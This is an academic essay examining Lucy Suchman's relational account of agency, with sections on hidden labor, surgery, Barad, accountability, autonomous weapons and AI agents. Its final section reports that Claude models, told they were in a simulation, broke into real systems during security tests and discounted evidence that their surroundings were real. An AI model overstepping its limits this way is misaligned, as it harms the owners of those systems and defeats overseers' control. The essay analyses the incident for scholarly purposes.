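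Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora think that exposing the human labor behind seemingly autonomous machines is not enough. In *Surrogate Humanity*, a 2015 article that shares its title with their 2019 book, they ask which humans are meant by the promise that machines will free "humans" from drudgery. European colonizers had treated full humanity as a rank that some peoples held and others still had to earn, and they assigned degraded work to those others. A "surrogate human" is a technology that takes the place of the degraded worker. Even if it does the job perfectly, people still believe that such work belongs to a lower kind of being.

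Atanasoski and Vora's best example is Alfred, a service in which people do the work. The company, which won a contest for technology startups in 2014, charged subscribers $99 a month to have someone buy their groceries, collect their dry cleaning and arrange for a cleaner. It called each worker "Alfred". A subscriber could send a photograph of the house keys for copying and never meet the person who used them. A journalist who tried the service worried at first about unfair labor practices, but the prospect of coming home to finished errands won her over. Atanasoski and Vora observe that an Alfred does the job well by leaving no trace of having been there. Unlike Suchman's software agent, which was a program in the role of Jeeves, the company used software to make a person seem like a program.

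Alfred also shows why disclosure has limited effect. Its subscribers knew that people were doing their laundry, so critics had no secret to reveal. If the workers were badly off, better terms would have helped them more than publicity.

### Labor in building and labor in use

The fact that people made a machine does not show that it isn't autonomous, though several of these writers treat it as if it did. A house stands after its carpenters have gone home. Similarly, someone who labeled images for a training set last year is not at work when the finished model recognizes a picture today. By contrast, an operator who steers a robot through a hug is at work, and so is a moderator who screens a system's output as it runs. The claim that labor "animates" AI therefore fits the operator and the moderator much better than it fits the labeler.

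A direct test is to give machines whole jobs, with no freelancer secretly finishing them, and see what they deliver. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, later reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

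This seriously challenges Suchman's forecast that service work will stay human wherever workers deliver the result as a file. The weak evidence she took from Chasin cannot outweigh a sixteenfold rise in about a year. Agents still fell short on more than half the projects, and a client has to describe the job and check the result, which is new work of the kind Cowan identified. But checking a project usually takes less time than doing it, and the person who checks it may not be the one who used to be paid to do it.

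The forecast is safer for the work that Chasin mainly wrote about, such as cleaning a house or bathing a patient. The index has no bearing on this work, which can't be sent over the internet as a freelance project. The forecast is less safe for factory work. Atanasoski and Vora maintain that human labor remains irreplaceable, yet they quote the economic theorist Jeremy Rifkin on a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms took the place of most of the workers, matching the output of its Chinese counterpart with a tenth of the workforce.

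The claim about credit and pay does not depend on any of these numbers. If a company presents a model as its own achievement and leaves out the Venezuelan workers who prepared the data, the omission is the same whether the model completes 2% of projects or all of them. Suchman's sources show that such omissions are common. Deciding what the workers should have received is a separate question that requires knowing their wages, hours and alternatives, and having some view of a fair share.

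## Agency as a relation between people and machines

In the second half of the chapter, Suchman argues that people, like robots, do not act from self-contained capacities. What people can do depends on the tools, machines and other people around them, and such combinations are not always good for them. So when a robot turns out to have a human operator, she does not conclude that the operator is the real agent and the robot a prop.

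Suchman begins with artificial limbs and other prostheses, which some writers after Haraway had celebrated as extensions of the body. Sarah Jain pointed out in 1999 that a prosthesis can wound as well as enable. The fit is often painful, and the wearer has to work at it and endure it, though the word "augmentation" suggests that it is smooth. Jain does not conclude that people should do without prostheses. An artificial leg may chafe and still let its wearer climb the stairs, so nobody can judge from a general view of human-machine mixtures, hopeful or gloomy, whether a particular leg suits its wearer.

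Adam's question about the universal knower also applies to the bodies used in medical imaging. The Visible Human Project built a three-dimensional anatomy of "the" human body from scans and frozen slices of two corpses. Suchman cites feminist scholars who ask how such particular bodies, one of them a criminal's, came to stand for everyone's.

### Keyhole surgery and slot machines

Suchman then moves from the single body to sociomaterial assemblages of people and things, which last only as long as people keep them going. Her fullest example is keyhole surgery. In open surgery, the surgeon can look through the cut, but keyhole cuts are too small for that, so the team follows the operation on screens that show a camera's view. Seeing inside the patient depends on the camera, the screens and the people who set them up.

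Nurses, most of them women, do most of the setting up in the operating theatre. Margun Aanestad studied this work and found that changing one part of the arrangement required changes elsewhere. She called this continual adjustment "design in configuration". In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman uses the study to argue against the idea that only inventors in laboratories do design. Some design happens in the operating theatre, though few people would call those who do it designers. The operation comes to depend more on the nurses, even though they stand at the edge of the room.

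Rachel Prentice studied such operations from the surgeon's side. Experienced surgeons told her that, although they watched on a screen, they felt closer to the site of the operation and felt the instruments as extensions of their own bodies. Prentice describes the surgeon's body as rejoining the patient's body after the technology has divided it.

These two findings are in tension, because an instrument can feel like part of the surgeon's hand only if someone has arranged everything else so well that she can forget about it, and she may then forget the nurses too. Suchman therefore thinks it is not enough to say, as many STS scholars do, that people and machines shape each other. One also has to ask who benefits from a particular arrangement and who is overlooked.

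Suchman also concludes from Aanestad's study that the capacity for action is collective "rather than inherent in specific network elements". The example of keyhole surgery does not fully support this conclusion. The operation stops if the camera fails, but it would also stop if someone without surgical training replaced the surgeon. The surgeon has years of training before the operation begins and keeps her skills when it ends. The operation is a joint achievement, but its participants also have abilities of their own.

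Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia, which Suchman also discusses, is better evidence that agency can shift between people and machines. As a patient loses consciousness, staff and machines gradually take over the functions that keep the patient alive. They hand these back as the patient wakes, though they can hand back breathing only if the patient is able to breathe. Under anaesthesia, the patient cannot speak but still gives signs that the anaesthetist has to read.

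An assemblage can also do harm while working just as its makers intended. Natasha Schüll found that the designers of digital slot machines in Las Vegas cut the time between bets, reduced the movements players had to make and shaped the seats to keep players' blood circulating. The gamblers wanted much the same thing as the designers. They sought "the zone", a state in which time, money and the body seem to disappear, and an addicted player said the point was to keep playing, not to win. These machines would rate highly if judged only by how well person and machine worked together.

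### Barad's cut

Suchman uses Barad's work to explain how the boundary between person and machine can shift. The word "interaction" implies that two things exist before they meet. Barad replaces it with "intra-action", a relation from which separate things emerge.

Barad takes measurement in physics as a model and, following Niels Bohr, treats the observed object and the means of observing it as one whole, called the "phenomenon". Each apparatus makes a different "cut" within that whole, separating the object from whatever observes it. Until there is a cut, there is no separate object to measure or manipulate. Barad therefore calls the relation "ontologically primitive", meaning that it comes before the things it relates. Physicists still cannot get any result they like, because materials "kick back".

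Charles Goodwin's observations of archaeologists recording soil color help illustrate this, though Suchman uses them for a slightly different purpose. An archaeologist wets some dirt on a trowel and holds it behind a hole in a chart of standard colors. This turns what was only brown dirt into a color that other archaeologists can compare with their own finds, and the archaeologist into a person who has shown that she can read one. Real dirt never quite matches the chart, which is a mild case of kicking back.

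The same thing happens at a computer. Susanne Bødker observed that people usually work "through the interface", with their attention on a text or a colleague. When something goes wrong, their attention shifts to the interface itself. The line between a person's equipment and their problem can therefore move repeatedly as they work.

Barad presents all this as a consequence of Bohr's physics. The philosophers Jan Faye and Rasmus Jaksland dispute that in *Barad, Bohr, and Quantum Mechanics* (2021). They argue that many of Barad's conclusions depart from Bohr's views and that the theory is at best consistent with quantum mechanics. If they are right, physics gives no reason to accept Barad's metaphysics, though a reader may still find it attractive.

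Most of Suchman's use of Barad survives this objection. She needs the claim that people draw the line between humans and machines in particular practices, and could draw some of these lines differently. Her evidence for it comes from copiers and operating theatres and does not depend on Bohr. This evidence does not establish the stronger claim that relations come before the things they relate. The surgeon and the camera both existed before the operation, and the operation brought about a surgeon who sees by camera. Suchman does endorse the stronger claim, and opens *Agencies in Technology Design* with Barad's sentence "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". She gives no independent argument for it, and her case studies do not depend on it.

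Suchman argues that people are responsible for the boundaries they help to draw, or as Barad puts it, "accountability is mandatory". People need boundaries to make sense of anything, but nature does not determine where those boundaries fall, and drawing them has consequences. The argument works only where someone could have drawn the line elsewhere, as the engineers at PARC could have when they decided what the copier would register as input.

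### Located accountability

Taking responsibility for a boundary is harder when thousands of people helped draw it. In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, Suchman (2000) draws on her years at Xerox, where researchers, product developers and sales staff passed work to people they had mostly never met. She admits that in some real sense nobody there was responsible for the outcome, and that people can use this as an excuse.

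Suchman describes two habits that make the excuse easier. In "design from nowhere", designers offer solutions to users in general and lose track of their own position. In "detached intimacy", engineers are deeply involved with their colleagues and employer but cut off from outsiders who might challenge them, and they leave questions of responsibility to the company. Her alternative is located accountability. She wants designers to give up the idea that they control a technology, which she thinks was always an illusion, and to take responsibility for it by staying involved with its effects.

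Adam took this as a complaint that nobody will accept ultimate responsibility for a system because its designer is hard to identify. Suchman corrects her in a footnote to the chapter, arguing that responsible design cannot rest on individual responsibility alone because no designer fully controls a system's effects. It requires continuing engagement with the dilemmas and disputes that the system brings.

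She had faced such a dilemma at a large law firm, where she and her colleagues were trying out new technology. The firm's attorneys told them that the litigation support staff, who worked on a lower floor the attorneys seldom visited, did mindless work that was well suited to automation or outsourcing. The researchers found temporary workers there, supervised by a former paralegal, examining thousands of documents and coding them for a database, which took interpretation and judgment. They also found that the attorneys' own work included a good deal of tedium. So they began working with the supervisor to design a system that would automate the dull parts of coding and leave the judgment to her staff.

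The firm's director of technology then told the researchers that senior management was thinking of sending the documents to the Philippines. He asked them not to tell the supervisor, who did not know the extent of the plan. They kept the secret but offered him a progress report, which they reviewed with the supervisor beforehand. In it they argued that the firm would lose the value of the coding if it automated the work or sent it elsewhere. The project ended with a prototype. Meanwhile, the staff found a faster way of working and fended off cheaper outside bids, and their jobs seemed safe for the moment.

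Suchman's candid account shows how much her principle leaves open. By going downstairs, the researchers learned what the attorneys did not know. But their involvement did not settle whether they owed more to the director who had confided in them or to the woman whose department senior management might close, and they kept from her the fact she most needed. Located accountability is good advice about where designers should look, but it does not replace rules about what they owe people, or a law that makes a company pay for harm whether or not any one employee controlled the outcome.

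### Who takes the risk

Suchman's principle also applies to critics, who, like designers, can stand at a distance. Kember worried that feminists who wrote about artificial life, the attempt to build programs and robots that behave like living things, had stayed outside the field and so could only criticize it. She argued that, seen from inside, its practitioners disagreed among themselves as much as feminists did. She urged feminists to risk a dialogue with them, without expecting it to solve anything.

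Suchman suggests in reply that the risk must be mutual, and asks whether feminists are really the ones who have failed to take it. She adds in a footnote that the other side may take over a critic's position and use it to strengthen its own, which she considers worse than having one's convictions shaken. She had reason to worry, since Phoebe Sengers had observed that AI researchers now routinely mentioned the situated nature of thought, but that most had not considered what it implied for their own relation to the things they studied.

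Suchman wants engineers to take on some of the risk, and she relies on Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, for this. Agre called for a "critical technical practice", in which people who build systems examine the history and assumptions of their methods as part of the work. In return, Suchman agrees to criticize by questioning assumptions, without ridicule.

Her later work with David Gray Widder and Sireesh Gururaja comes close to what Agre had in mind. The three studied grant solicitations that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023. Gururaja, a doctoral student in language processing whom the department was funding, built the tool they used to search the solicitations. They found that even calls for "basic research" drew academics into a warfighting agenda. The department would affirm the progress made so far and then name an outstanding problem, which justified the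 next round of funding.

### Autonomous weapons and AI agents

Weapons are a severe test for a relational view of agency, because if the capacity to kill belongs to a whole arrangement of people and machines, everyone in it can blame someone or something else. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Suchman and Jutta Weber (2016) treat autonomy as an effect of how people connect humans with machines and distinguish between them, not as an intrinsic capacity of a weapon or of anything else. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman writes that precisely because human action has become so hard to separate from technology, there is "an urgent need to reinstate human deliberation" in matters of life and death.

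To argue that people should make the final decision even though people and machines are inseparable, Suchman has to hold that the two are not alike. She follows Barad in asking for an account of their differences as well as their relations. Her conclusion also needs the premise that a person can deliberate about a killing and answer for it in a way that a weapon cannot. That premise is plausible, but it is a claim about what humans and machines are, which she generally tries to avoid making. Suchman (2025), in *l/legal War*, returns to her 2016 testimony at the United Nations and looks beyond the legality of such weapons to the ways of framing war that sustain militarism.

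In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how people came to take AI for granted as a single thing while arguing about what it does. She says this works through "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", in a passage that Stephen Downes quotes on his website. For instance, an official who announces that "AI" will handle benefit claims has not said which program will do it or who will check the results. Suchman reads the term as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. This definition is more exact, but it describes how people build the systems and doesn't cover what the systems can do.

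The title of an interview (Suchman and Thimm, 2024) states Suchman's view of autonomy, that no machine "acts outside of relations with humans". If this means that people designed and built every machine, it is true of a thermostat and does not help distinguish a remote-controlled robot from one that runs by itself. The claim is more informative as advice to find out which relations a given machine depends on, and when.

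Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, apply a similar view to the AI agents that companies now sell. They cite *Human–machine autonomies* and Suchman's 1987 book, but not the handbook chapter. On their account, people attribute agency to one another in social life, and agency involves being answerable. An agent has rights and duties, and others can praise or blame it. They compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behavior, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability. They warn that a company that persuades the public its product is an agent can then blame the product when something goes wrong. They favor a licensing system that would settle who is accountable for the product.

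Their warning about blame is good, but they are less convincing when they call the idea of "increasing" agency nonsensical. Their own framework pairs accountability with what they call flexibility, the capacity to control one's behavior, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. These capacities come in degrees. An agent that can finish many freelance projects to a professional standard has more of them than one that can finish hardly any, regardless of how much agency people attribute to either. They also all but guaranteed that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because it sounded absurd to owe an agent a gift. People have since given agents a great deal of work without settling whether they could owe them a gift.

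The view that Suchman shares with Timaite and Castelle can be tested against incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, though none of the three had these incidents to consider. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

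A relational account explains the faulty setup well. People drew the boundary of the simulation and failed to maintain it, so they have to answer for it. The models' disregard of evidence is harder to explain this way, because another model in the same setup might have noticed the signs and stopped, and the difference would then lie in the models. Suchman could reply that people produced this tendency through training, so it too comes from relations. That is true, but the surgeon's skill also came from training, and she still takes it from one operating theatre to the next. Similarly, repairing the test setup would not change how the same models treat such evidence in the next one. The account can accommodate such tendencies if its proponents drop Barad's claim that agency is never an attribute and keep the more modest claim that no attribute explains an outcome by itself.
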